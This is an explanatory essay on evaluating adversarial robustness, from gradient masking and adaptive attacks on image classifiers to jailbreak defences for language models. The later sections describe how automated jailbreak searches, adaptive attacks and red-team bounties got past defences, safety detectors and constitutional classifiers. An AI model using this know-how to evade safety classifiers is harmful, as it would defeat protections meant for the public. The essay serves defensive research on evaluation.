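A weak search for attacks can make a language model look safer than it is. The same thing happened repeatedly with image classifiers, even though the standard search over pixels is strong. Researchers published dozens of defences that stopped existing attacks but had little or no robustness, because they made the search fail without removing the adversarial examples. Testing whether a defence does more than that requires an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of how the defence works.

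### A loss curve turned into a staircase

PGD follows the gradient, so a defence can stop it by making the gradient zero, random or misleading. Researchers call this gradient masking. In the invented example below, a pixel has a brightness of 121, and the attacker may raise it by up to 8 levels. With two classes, the classifier gives the wrong answer once the loss passes 0.69, where the probability on the right label drops below 50%. Without a defence, the loss rises by 0.1 per level. The defence rounds the brightness down to a multiple of 4 before classifying, so the loss stays flat between multiples of 4 and jumps at each one.

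| Brightness raised by | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss without the defence | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Gradient without the defence | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Loss with rounding | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Gradient with rounding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If PGD starts from the original image, it never changes the image, so the classifier appears robust. But raising the brightness by 7 levels, which is within the bound, still makes the classifier give the wrong answer. The rounding helped slightly, since 5 levels were enough without it.

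An attacker who knows about the rounding can get around it in two ways. The first is to compare the loss at points further apart. Between 0 and 8 levels, the loss rises from 0.1 to 0.9, an average of 0.1 per level, which matches the slope of the original line. The second is to keep the rounding when computing the loss but ignore it when computing the gradient, which works because the rounded image is nearly the same as the original. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, developed the second method into a general technique for attacking defences that contain a step with no useful gradient.

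Thermometer encoding is a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that on a ten-level scale 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Because the encoding changes in steps, small changes to a pixel often leave its row the same. When its inventors attacked the defence on CIFAR-10, changing each pixel value by at most about 8/255, the classifier kept 50% accuracy. A later attack reduced that to 0%.

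### Ten detectors

Some defences try to detect adversarial images and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors from seven papers, and none withstood an attacker who knew how it worked. One detector, a network with an extra output class for adversarial images, had caught 98.5% of adversarial digits made by an attacker unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner ran their usual attack on the whole network, including the extra class, and succeeded every time. The average l-2 change they needed rose by only 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26.

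Another detector checked for variation in directions in which adversarial digits vary but ordinary digits hardly do. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the borders of MNIST images, which are almost always black. Standard attacks brighten the border pixels slightly, but an attacker can leave them unchanged. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such border, the difference disappeared.

The detector that held up best ran the network many times with some of its units randomly switched off, and rejected images on which the answers varied. It still caught 60% of the images from the researchers' first adaptive attack. They then looked for changes that fooled many randomised copies of the network at once, which worked 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the changes had to be about five times as large as before, though people still couldn't see them. The detector made attacks harder, but anyone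 who had stopped testing after the first adaptive attack would have greatly overestimated it.

### How to recognise a hidden gradient

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Because they included every such paper, the results can't be due to picking weak targets. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. The team's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two defences used adversarial training, which means training on attacked images, and their claims held.

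Some defences masked the gradient without using flat steps. One resized and padded each image at random, so a gradient computed for one random choice was of little use for the next. Its inventors wrote that an attack covering many random choices would be "computationally impossible". Athalye's group averaged the gradient over a sample of the choices at each step, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. Another defence, PixelDefend, used a second network to clean up each image pixel by pixel before it was classified. The gradient tends to vanish or explode over such a long computation. Athalye's group left the cleaning step out of the gradient, as in the rounding example, and accuracy fell from 46% to 9%.

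The paper also lists signs that a gradient is masked. They are all cases in which an attacker with more options does worse than one with fewer:

- A one-step attack beats an attack with many steps.
- An attack without access to the weights beats one with access.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger bound does not help the attacker.
- The attack sometimes fails even with no bound at all.

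Thermometer encoding showed the second sign. When its inventors combined it with adversarial training, the network kept 80% accuracy under their white-box attack, but only 67% on images built to fool a different network. The improved attack reduced its accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept 47%, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust. The encoding had badly weakened the attack used in training, so the network did not become robust to stronger attacks.

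### Adaptive attacks that were too weak

By 2020 nearly everyone who proposed a defence also tried to attack it adaptively. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading conferences to represent different ideas, and got past all of them with well-known methods. The table gives some of their results alongside those from 2018. All are for CIFAR-10 except random resizing, which used ImageNet. The perturbation bound is about 8/255 except for the diverse ensemble, where it is 0.01.

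| Defence | Re-tested in | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | After a better attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 2018 | 50% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 2018 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 2020 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 2020 | 57% | under 5% |
| Diverse ensemble | 2020 | 48.4% | 0% |
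| Mixup inference | 2020 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| One detector per class | 2020 | 55% | 37% |

The k-winners network sets all but the largest values in each layer to zero, and its inventors designed it to make the gradient useless. Tramèr and colleagues plotted its loss along a random direction and found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, like the staircase above but far more irregular. They averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image and followed the average.

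The error-correcting defence kept nearly 40% accuracy at a perturbation bound of 0.5. At that bound an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, so no classifier should do better than the 10% expected from guessing. Its inventors had read the curve of accuracy against perturbation size as evidence against gradient masking. Accuracy stayed high because the defence used a series of logarithms and exponentials that cancelled out on paper but made the gradient numerically unstable. Removing them was most of what the attack needed to succeed.

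The original test of the diverse ensemble, a group of networks trained to disagree about the wrong answers, stopped too early, after 10 steps. Nothing in the defence hid the gradient. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 50 steps lowered it to 20%, 250 steps lowered it to 10%, and making three attempts per image lowered it to 7%. The researchers then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted image and works back toward the original, and repeating it a few times reduced accuracy to zero.

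The defence with one detector per class failed for another reason. It picks the class whose detector gives the highest score. The original adaptive attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes, but it could do that by raising every score equally, which leaves the classification unchanged. Tramèr's group call such a loss inconsistent, because an attack can maximise it and still fail. They had at first expected this defence to hold, but targeting each wrong class in turn reduced its accuracy to 37%.

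The last two rows of the table show that a network could keep some accuracy even after an attacker got past its defence. Mixup inference, for example, averages the network's answers over blends of the image with other images. This added almost nothing to the network's accuracy under attack, which was already 42.5% because of its training.

The problem continued after 2020. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini demonstrated an attack on a defence published at a leading computer-security conference. The classifier had 92% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. Under the attack that the defence's inventors supplied, accuracy on the images tested rose to 100%. Since following the gradient in one direction made the classifier more accurate, Carlini reversed the direction by changing one character of the code, and accuracy fell to 5%. He picked this single case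 for effect, but reviewers had accepted a paper in which the attack made the classifier more accurate.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Many of these mistakes came from settings that someone had to choose by hand, such as the step size. Croce and Hein (2020) tried to remove these choices in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Their test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

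The first is a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls. The second uses the same search with a different loss, because the usual cross-entropy loss has a weakness that a defence can exploit by accident. Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 5, 3 and 1. The probability on the top class is 87%, and the gradient is easy to follow. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of the network's answers, but the probability becomes so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein therefore divide one difference between scores by another:

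$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, the loss is $-(5-3)/(5-1) = -0.5$, and multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves it at −0.5. One CIFAR-10 network kept 79.7% accuracy under the first attack but only 41.2% under the second.

The other two attacks search differently, so a defence that happens to stop one method is less likely to stop them all. One looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the classifier's answer. The other changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help the attack, without using gradients.

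Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers, without adjusting it to any of them. For 48 of the models, it found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. For the remaining model, the result was within 0.03 points of the reported figure.

AutoAttack's developers describe it as a minimum test, and it does miss some weaknesses. A k-winners network kept 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while a similar network kept only 0.16% under an attack Tramèr designed by hand. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic tool can be enough, because for any given attack someone can build a defence that stops it but has no robustness to others.

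The public ranking *RobustBench* deals with this partly by refusing to rank some defences. Its organisers run AutoAttack themselves at fixed bounds, flag results that look unreliable, and invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks. They exclude three kinds of classifier:

- **Classifiers whose gradient is generally zero.** These need a special attack for each design, and the organisers knew of none that relied on this alone and achieved competitive robustness.
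- **Classifiers that use randomness when they answer.** The same image can get different labels on different runs, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes.
- **Classifiers that run an optimisation loop before answering.** Computing a gradient through the loop is very expensive or impractical.

One of the thirteen defences Tramèr tested shows why randomness is a problem. It randomly mislabelled unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. If the rate is 5% and the runs are independent, someone who submits the same photograph 50 times has a 92% chance ($1 - 0.95^{50}$) of getting at least one wrong answer.

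Because of the exclusions, a good defence of an unusual kind can't appear in the ranking. The organisers accept this because they prefer a reliable ranking to one open to every kind of defence, and given the record up to 2020 that seems right. The ranking also made the lack of progress visible. Carlini says in his talk that the early results made him optimistic because they seemed to be on course for about 90%, but that scores then levelled off. He puts the total at more than nine thousand papers in ten years.

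### Can a language model do the testing?

If breaking a defence takes an expert, one option is to automate the work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how often language-model agents could break published image defences by themselves. Their agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises, but only 13% of the real ones. A stronger language model broke more of the real defences (21%) but fewer of the exercises (54%).

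The gap suggests that much of the difficulty comes from working with real research code rather than from knowing the standard attacks. The reversal between the two models is also a reason not to judge such agents on tidy exercises. The figures are from March 2025, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do. They are better evidence that the task was hard to automate, even though a program could check every answer.

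### What tests of language models lack

The same pattern has appeared in language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues got past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks. The original papers for most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

Defences need to be tested against attackers who know them, for language models as well as image classifiers. In both cases, the defender has to commit to a design, the attacker can then study it, and one successful attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness. The methods for checking whether an attack was strong enough have carried over to language models much less well, because they rely on a fixed goal, a limit on how much the input can change, and a reliable optimiser.

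Harm has no formal definition, so automated searches for jailbreaks often use a loss that favours replies opening with a phrase of agreement. In the terms of Tramèr and colleagues, this loss is inconsistent, because such a reply may still be harmless and a harmful one can begin some other way. Someone testing an image classifier can fix such a flaw by deriving a better loss from the real goal, a wrong label, but someone testing for jailbreaks has no formally defined goal to derive one from.

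Testers can check an attack on an image classifier by raising the limit on how much it may change the image. Once the attack may replace the whole picture, it should always succeed, so one that still fails must be faulty. A jailbreaker can already send any text, so there is no limit to raise, and nothing guarantees that a successful prompt exists, since a model that refused everything would resist them all. When an attack on a language model fails, testers therefore can't use this check to tell whether the defence is good or the attack is bad.

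The lack of a comparable optimiser for text makes the remaining signs hard to interpret. If an attack without access to the weights beats one with access, an image researcher suspects that the defence has masked the gradient. On language models, people typing prompts have often beaten gradient-based searches even when nobody had tried to hide the gradient, so the same sign would appear for many models with no defence at all. A trained attacker such as GPT-Red could become a standard minimum test for text, as AutoAttack is for images, but a defence that stopped it might still fail against an attack designed for that defence.

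## Adversarial training and certified robustness

The two defences that held up in Athalye's 2018 tests both used adversarial training, which repeatedly attacks the network during training and teaches it to label the attacked images correctly. Stronger attacks have so far failed to lower the accuracy of these defences much, but there is no proof that none will. Certified robustness provides a proof that no change within a stated bound can alter the model's answer on a given input. Both methods work on images, but they considerably reduce accuracy on unaltered images and require much more computation. They are harder to apply to language models because a jailbreaker can send any text.

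### One step of adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues look for weights that make the worst-case loss small:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change $\delta$ that raises the loss most while the weights $\theta$ stay fixed. The minimum outside is the developer's problem of choosing weights that keep this worst-case loss low. One training step on CIFAR-10 goes as follows.

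1. Take a small batch of training images and move each to a random point within 8 brightness levels of the original.
2. Run seven steps of PGD against the current weights, moving each pixel value by 2 levels per step.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the attacked images and their original labels.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to lower that loss, and discard the attacked images.

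When the same photograph comes up again, the weights have changed, so the program has to attack it afresh.

This procedure ignores the fact that a small change in the weights could also change which $\delta$ is worst. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, shows that under certain conditions the gradient computed at the worst image is still a correct gradient for the worst-case loss. Real networks don't quite meet these conditions, because their loss has kinks and PGD finds the worst image only approximately, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

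A linear classifier shows what the attack changes. The invented cat picture described earlier has an ear-shape measurement of 1 and a faint-texture measurement of 0.1, and an attacker can change each by 0.2. Suppose a logistic regression model starts with weights of 1 and 4 and takes one training step with a step size of 1.

| | Ordinary step | Adversarial step |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements used | 1 and 0.1 | 0.8 and −0.1 |
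| Score before the step | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Probability of "cat" | 80% | 60% |
| New weight on ear shape | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| New weight on texture | 4.02 | 3.96 |

Both measurements of the unaltered picture are evidence for "cat", so the ordinary step raises both weights. The attacker flips the sign of the texture measurement but can only weaken the ear-shape evidence. The adversarial step therefore lowers the weight on texture, and it raises the weight on ear shape more than the ordinary step does.

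Each PGD step takes a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary training step. With seven PGD steps per weight update, adversarial training takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

### Why stronger attacks did not break it

The network that Mądry's group adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 had 87.3% accuracy on clean images, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. On images built to fool a separately trained copy, it was 64.2%. Attacks were stronger with more steps and with access to the weights, as one would expect if the network isn't masking its gradient.

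Adversarial training adds no component that could hide the gradient, so an adaptive attacker can only search harder for adversarial examples. Harder searches have found few additional ones. RobustBench lists the group's network at 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than two points below the figure published in 2017.

However, the attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry's group trained with the one-step attack at the same bound, the networks learned to handle the narrow range of images that attack produces and had no robustness to PGD.

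### Outside the training bound

Adversarial training protects mostly against the changes that the attacker was allowed to make during training. Mądry's MNIST network kept its accuracy against perturbations up to 0.3, the bound used in training, but its accuracy fell sharply soon beyond that.

A network trained against attacks bounded in one norm can also be vulnerable to attacks bounded in another. An attack with an l-2 bound of 0.5 can change a single pixel value by half the brightness range, while training at an l-infinity bound of 8/255 exposes the network only to changes of up to 8/255 in each value. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models and found that considering the worst of several norms lowered accuracy by an average of 23.5 percentage points.

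Developers could defend a wider bound instead, but this is much harder. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD had a robust accuracy of 47.0% at a bound of 8/255, 22.3% at 16/255 and 11.5% at 32/255, which is close to the 10% that guessing would give.

### Where results stand

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by about 30 percentage points since Mądry's network. The table gives the leading figures from RobustBench for a perturbation bound of 8/255.

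| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Best of 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Best of 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| Best of 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Most of the rise had come by 2020. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the leading network on 300 million synthetic images, about 6,000 for every real image in the CIFAR-10 training set. Their network still ranked first in 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026).

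*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names a different leader, with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. This is Bartoldson's network with MeanSparse, an added operation that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. The 75.28% comes from AutoAttack alone. An attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered robust accuracy to 73.10%, below the original network's, so RobustBench ranks the modified network second.

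Bunzel examined how much clean accuracy models lose through robust training, which papers on the subject seldom report. He compared all 186 models in RobustBench with ordinary models, both the best on record and ones with the same or a similar architecture. The last two columns show how many percentage points lower the robust models' clean accuracy was on average.

| Dataset and bound | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to similar architecture |
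|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-2, 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, the most robust network in RobustBench has 75.2% clean accuracy and 42.7% robust accuracy.

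These averages include old and weak models, but the leading robust models also have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones. MeanSparse's clean accuracy is 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model, which scores 99.5%. The ten most robust ImageNet models average 77.9% clean accuracy, 13.1 points below the best ordinary model's 91.0%. The best ordinary models also differ in design, so the last column of the table is a fairer estimate of the accuracy lost to robust training itself. About half of Bunzel's matches use a related architecture because nobody had published an ordinary result for the exact one, but all 30 ImageNet matches are exact.

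### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a dataset on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. There are two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and each input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

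If $p = 0.95$, the strong feature gives the right class 95% of the time. If $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d} = 0.03$, each weak feature is normally distributed with a mean of 0.03 or −0.03, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 1, so by itself it is barely better than a coin toss. Averaging all 10,000 weak features reduces the standard deviation to 0.01. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time.

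An attacker who can change each value by $2\eta = 0.06$ can shift the average of every weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03, making these features look exactly like those of the other class. A classifier that uses only their average is then right 0.1% of the time. A change of this size hardly affects the strong feature, whose values are 1 and −1.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that every accurate classifier has this problem. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, its robust accuracy is at most

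$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of cases. Because the classifier can make mistakes on only 1% of inputs, it can fail in at most a fifth of those cases, and in the other four-fifths it has to follow the weak features against the strong one. The attacker can create the same conflict in the remaining 95% of cases by reversing the weak features. The classifier will again follow them at least four-fifths of the time, but now they are wrong, so it is right in at most a fifth of that 95%, which is 19%.

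More data would not help, because the conflict between accuracy and robustness is in the distribution itself. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack, so in this example robustness lowers accuracy on unattacked inputs by about five points.

One objection is that people label photographs accurately and small changes don't fool them, so accuracy and robustness can't conflict on real images. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models also use brittle patterns that people ignore. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) objects more directly that in the standard image datasets, pictures of different classes are further apart than the usual bounds allow an attacker to move them, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust on those pictures must exist. Overlapping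 classes therefore don't force the trade-off there, as they do in the constructed dataset, but training on a limited number of pictures may still fail to find a classifier that is both accurate and robust on new ones.

Nobody has shown that making a network robust on photographs must lower its accuracy, but so far it nearly always has. Only two of Bunzel's robust models were more accurate than the ordinary model they were matched with, each by 0.4 points. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that the more accurate ones were generally less robust. Since then, accuracy and robustness have risen together among adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, so much of the loss in 2018 was due to poor methods or too little data. Networks can also trade one for the other. An ensemble in RobustBench that mixes an ordinary and a robust network has 95.2%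 clean accuracy, 1.6 points more than Bartoldson's, and 68.1% robust accuracy, 5.7 points less.

### Randomised smoothing

A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to an image can fool the classifier, so there is no need to search for attacks. Some methods bound the values that each layer of the network can produce across the whole set of permitted images. If the correct class has the highest score everywhere within the final bounds, no attack can succeed. The bounds get looser with every layer, so these methods have worked only on fairly small networks.

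Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid analysing the network at all. They add random noise to many copies of the image, classify each copy with an ordinary network $f$, and take the most common answer:

$$g(x) = \text{the class } c \text{ for which } \Pr\big(f(x+\text{noise}) = c\big) \text{ is highest}$$

The noise on each pixel value is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose that the most common class has a probability of at least $p_A$ and every other class has a probability of at most $p_B$. The answer of $g$ then stays the same for every change whose l-2 norm is smaller than

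$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a normally distributed quantity falls with probability $p$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is 2.33 and $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ is −2.33, so the radius is $0.25 \times 4.65$, or about 1.16.

To see why, suppose that the attacker moves the image by a distance of 1, which moves the cloud of noisy copies around it by two standard deviations. Cohen and colleagues assume only that the network answered "cat" on 99% of the old cloud. In the worst case, the network separates "cat" from everything else with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move, 2.33 standard deviations from the old centre. The boundary is now 0.33 standard deviations from the new centre, so 63% of the new cloud is still on the "cat" side.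 "Cat" loses its majority only when the image has moved 2.33 standard deviations, a distance of 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from the class probabilities alone.

The result is consistent with the finding that training on random noise hardly protects a network from attack, because the protection comes from the vote. A single noisy copy, or the clean image, can still be close to an error, but to change the vote the attacker has to change the answer on most of the noisy copies. Cohen's group does train $f$ on noisy images, since a network trained without such heavy noise would classify the copies badly.

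The program estimates the probabilities from samples because no one can compute them exactly. It picks the likely class from 100 noisy copies, then uses 100,000 more to find a lower limit for $p_A$. This takes about 110 seconds for one ImageNet picture. Because of the sampling, the certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The sampling also caps the radius at just under four standard deviations of the noise, even when all 100,000 copies get the same answer. Classifying a picture without a certificate needs far fewer copies and takes 0.15 seconds with 100.

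The table shows the results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labelled correctly with a certificate of at least the stated radius.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Clean accuracy | l-2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

More noise gives larger certificates but hides more of the picture, so clean accuracy falls. The certified radii are also small for ImageNet pictures. Changing every value in an ImageNet crop by 4/255, the bound used in RobustBench, gives an l-2 norm of about 6.1. An l-2 certificate of 3.0 therefore covers an attack within that bound only if the total change is much smaller than the bound allows.

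Proven robust accuracy under the l-infinity bound is also far below measured robust accuracy. The one CIFAR-10 network that RobustBench marks as verifiably robust has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255, less than half of Bartoldson's measured 73.71%. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. But AutoAttack measured 32.64% on the same network, so its true robust accuracy is between 32.24% and 32.64%. For Bartoldson's network, nobody knows how far the true figure is below the measured one.

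### Training language models on attacks

The min-max problem requires a set of permitted inputs, a loss that measures the attacker's success, and a search that comes close to the highest loss. Developers training a language model to resist jailbreaks have only rough substitutes for these. The simplest approach is to collect jailbreaks that worked and train the model to refuse them. Testers can then measure how often the model refuses those prompts and similar ones, but the training doesn't guarantee that it will refuse new kinds of jailbreaks. This approach is closer to training an image classifier on a fixed set of altered images than to Mądry's method, which attacks the current network at every training step.

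OpenAI's GPT-Red came closer to the adversarial training used for image classifiers by writing new attacks while the target models trained to resist them. But it had no bounded set of prompts to search and no guarantee of finding the worst one, so its results measure only how well the models resist that particular attacker.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested a related defence in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*. It adds a protective prompt, tuned against attacks, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. They attacked three models on 50 harmful requests, using an automated search with full access to the model and the defence. With the protective prompt, two models refused none of the requests and the third refused 2%. With no defence, and in three other settings, all three models refused none. The researchers counted refusals by looking for set phrases, so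 these figures don't show how many of the replies were harmful.

Details of the search greatly affected its success rate. Against a filter that blocks improbable text, the search succeeded 88.0% of the time within 100 steps. Using gradients to shortlist tokens lowered the rate to 42.7%, and ignoring small differences between how the model splits text into tokens during the search and during use lowered it to 9.3%. A defence tested only with the weaker versions would have looked much better than it was.

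Latent adversarial training restores a continuous search by attacking the model's internal vectors during training. At each step, a program uses the gradient to find a small vector that makes a harmful reply more likely when added to the embeddings or to a later layer's activations. The model learns to refuse despite the added vector. Developers can limit the vector's size and run PGD, much as they would with an image.

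Adversarial training on bounded changes to token embeddings takes less compute than searching over words, but the bound applies to vectors that no user can send. Replacing a single token can move its embedding well outside the bound, and a jailbreak written as a story changes the whole prompt. The training therefore provides no guarantee for text, or even for vectors within the bound, because projected gradient descent (PGD) may miss the worst one. Any benefit against jailbreaks has to be measured with text attacks.

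### Certificates for text

Smoothing extends to text if the noise is discrete. Chen's group certify a safety detector, a model that reads a request and decides whether it is harmful. One kind of noise hides each token in copies of the request with probability $\beta$. The smoothed detector's score is the share of these copies that the base detector flags.

Suppose that an attacker replaces $d$ tokens. With probability $\beta^d$, the noise hides all of them, and the copy looks the same as a copy of the original request. In every other case, the certificate has to assume the worst. If the original score is $p_A$, the score after the attack is therefore at least

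$$p_A - \big(1-\beta^d\big)$$

In a hypothetical example, the noise hides 90% of tokens, the original request scores 0.95, and the detector blocks any request that scores at least 0.5. With five replaced tokens, the guaranteed score is $0.95 - (1 - 0.9^5)$, or about 0.54, so the detector must still block the request. With six, it falls to 0.48, so the detector may not block it. This guarantee requires the detector to recognise a harmful request from a tenth of its tokens.

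The group got its best results with a different kind of noise, which replaces tokens with random ones. A detector based on GPT-4o was certified on AdvBench requests against an average of 2.02 changed tokens. When the attacker could change only tokens in a reserved stretch at the end of the prompt, the average for a detector based on a Llama model was 6.41.

If the smoothed detector blocks a request, it is guaranteed to keep blocking it after up to two tokens are replaced, apart from a small chance of sampling error. Few jailbreakers would have any reason to stay within that limit. On CIFAR-10, a small bound covers the image changes that people can't see, but two token replacements cover hardly any of the ways to reword a request. The guarantee also doesn't apply to harmful requests that the detector fails to block in their original wording.

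The certificate also doesn't cover what the language model writes. Chen and colleagues describe a way to certify the model's replies, given a perfect judge of whether a reply is safe, but they consider this hard to do in practice. They also discuss certifying that a reply won't begin with "sure". Many automated attacks need that opening, but such a guarantee would stop only those attacks.

Noise also makes a detector look more robust than it is. Chen's search found relatively few successful attacks on randomised defences, which still scored between 62% and 88%. The researchers don't believe these scores because they think the randomness obstructed the search. The measured score is an upper limit on a defence's true robustness and the certificate is a lower limit, and for text the two are far apart.

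### Separate input and output classifiers

Developers can also leave the language model unchanged and use other models, called classifiers, to screen its inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Anthropic, designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model generates example requests and replies for each kind, and programs translate and rephrase them and disguise them with known jailbreak methods. Another model writes further attacks from descriptions of those methods. The classifiers train on all of this and many harmless examples.

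After each new token, the output classifier uses the reply so far to estimate whether the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the reply. The input classifier blocks harmful requests. It also blocks requests for the model to encode its reply, because the output classifier might not be able to decode it.

An image classifier has no equivalent of the output check, because whether a label such as "dog" is wrong depends on the image. Instructions for a weapon, however, are unacceptable whatever the prompt was. Rando's group used this fact to explain why jailbreaks have no perturbation bound, but it also helps the defender, who can examine the reply without anticipating every possible prompt.

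Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a field. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten questions. None got all ten answered with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give, and none got more than six answered with a level of detail similar to that model's. One apparent success depended on a software error that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

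That version also refused far too many harmless requests, so the team built another. In automated tests, the later version refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts kept out of training, compared with 14% for the unprotected model. It increased the share of real traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and took 23.7% more computation to run. These are good results, but the 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the early version and the low refusal rate was measured on the later one, so the paper doesn't show that a single system both resisted human attackers and kept refusals low.

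The design provides no guarantees. The 95% figure depends on the attacks the team generated, partly with known methods like those used in training. The human test is stronger evidence because participants could adapt to the system, but it measures only what one group managed in a limited time. It also tested for universal jailbreaks, and participants did extract some harmful information. A developer who mainly wants to keep inexperienced attackers from getting reliable answers to a long series of questions can reasonably count that as success, whereas every failure lowers robust accuracy on images.

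## Whether larger models are less brittle

Language models have improved at most tasks as developers have made them larger, trained them on more data and let them compute longer before answering. Each of these changes might also make a model harder to attack, but their effects on robustness differ, and attackers can use more computation too.

### Size alone

Researchers have found adversarial examples in models of every size they have tried. Szegedy's group found them in networks with two layers of 100 units, and in 2026, altered photographs misled commercial assistants from several companies. Larger models might still fail less often.

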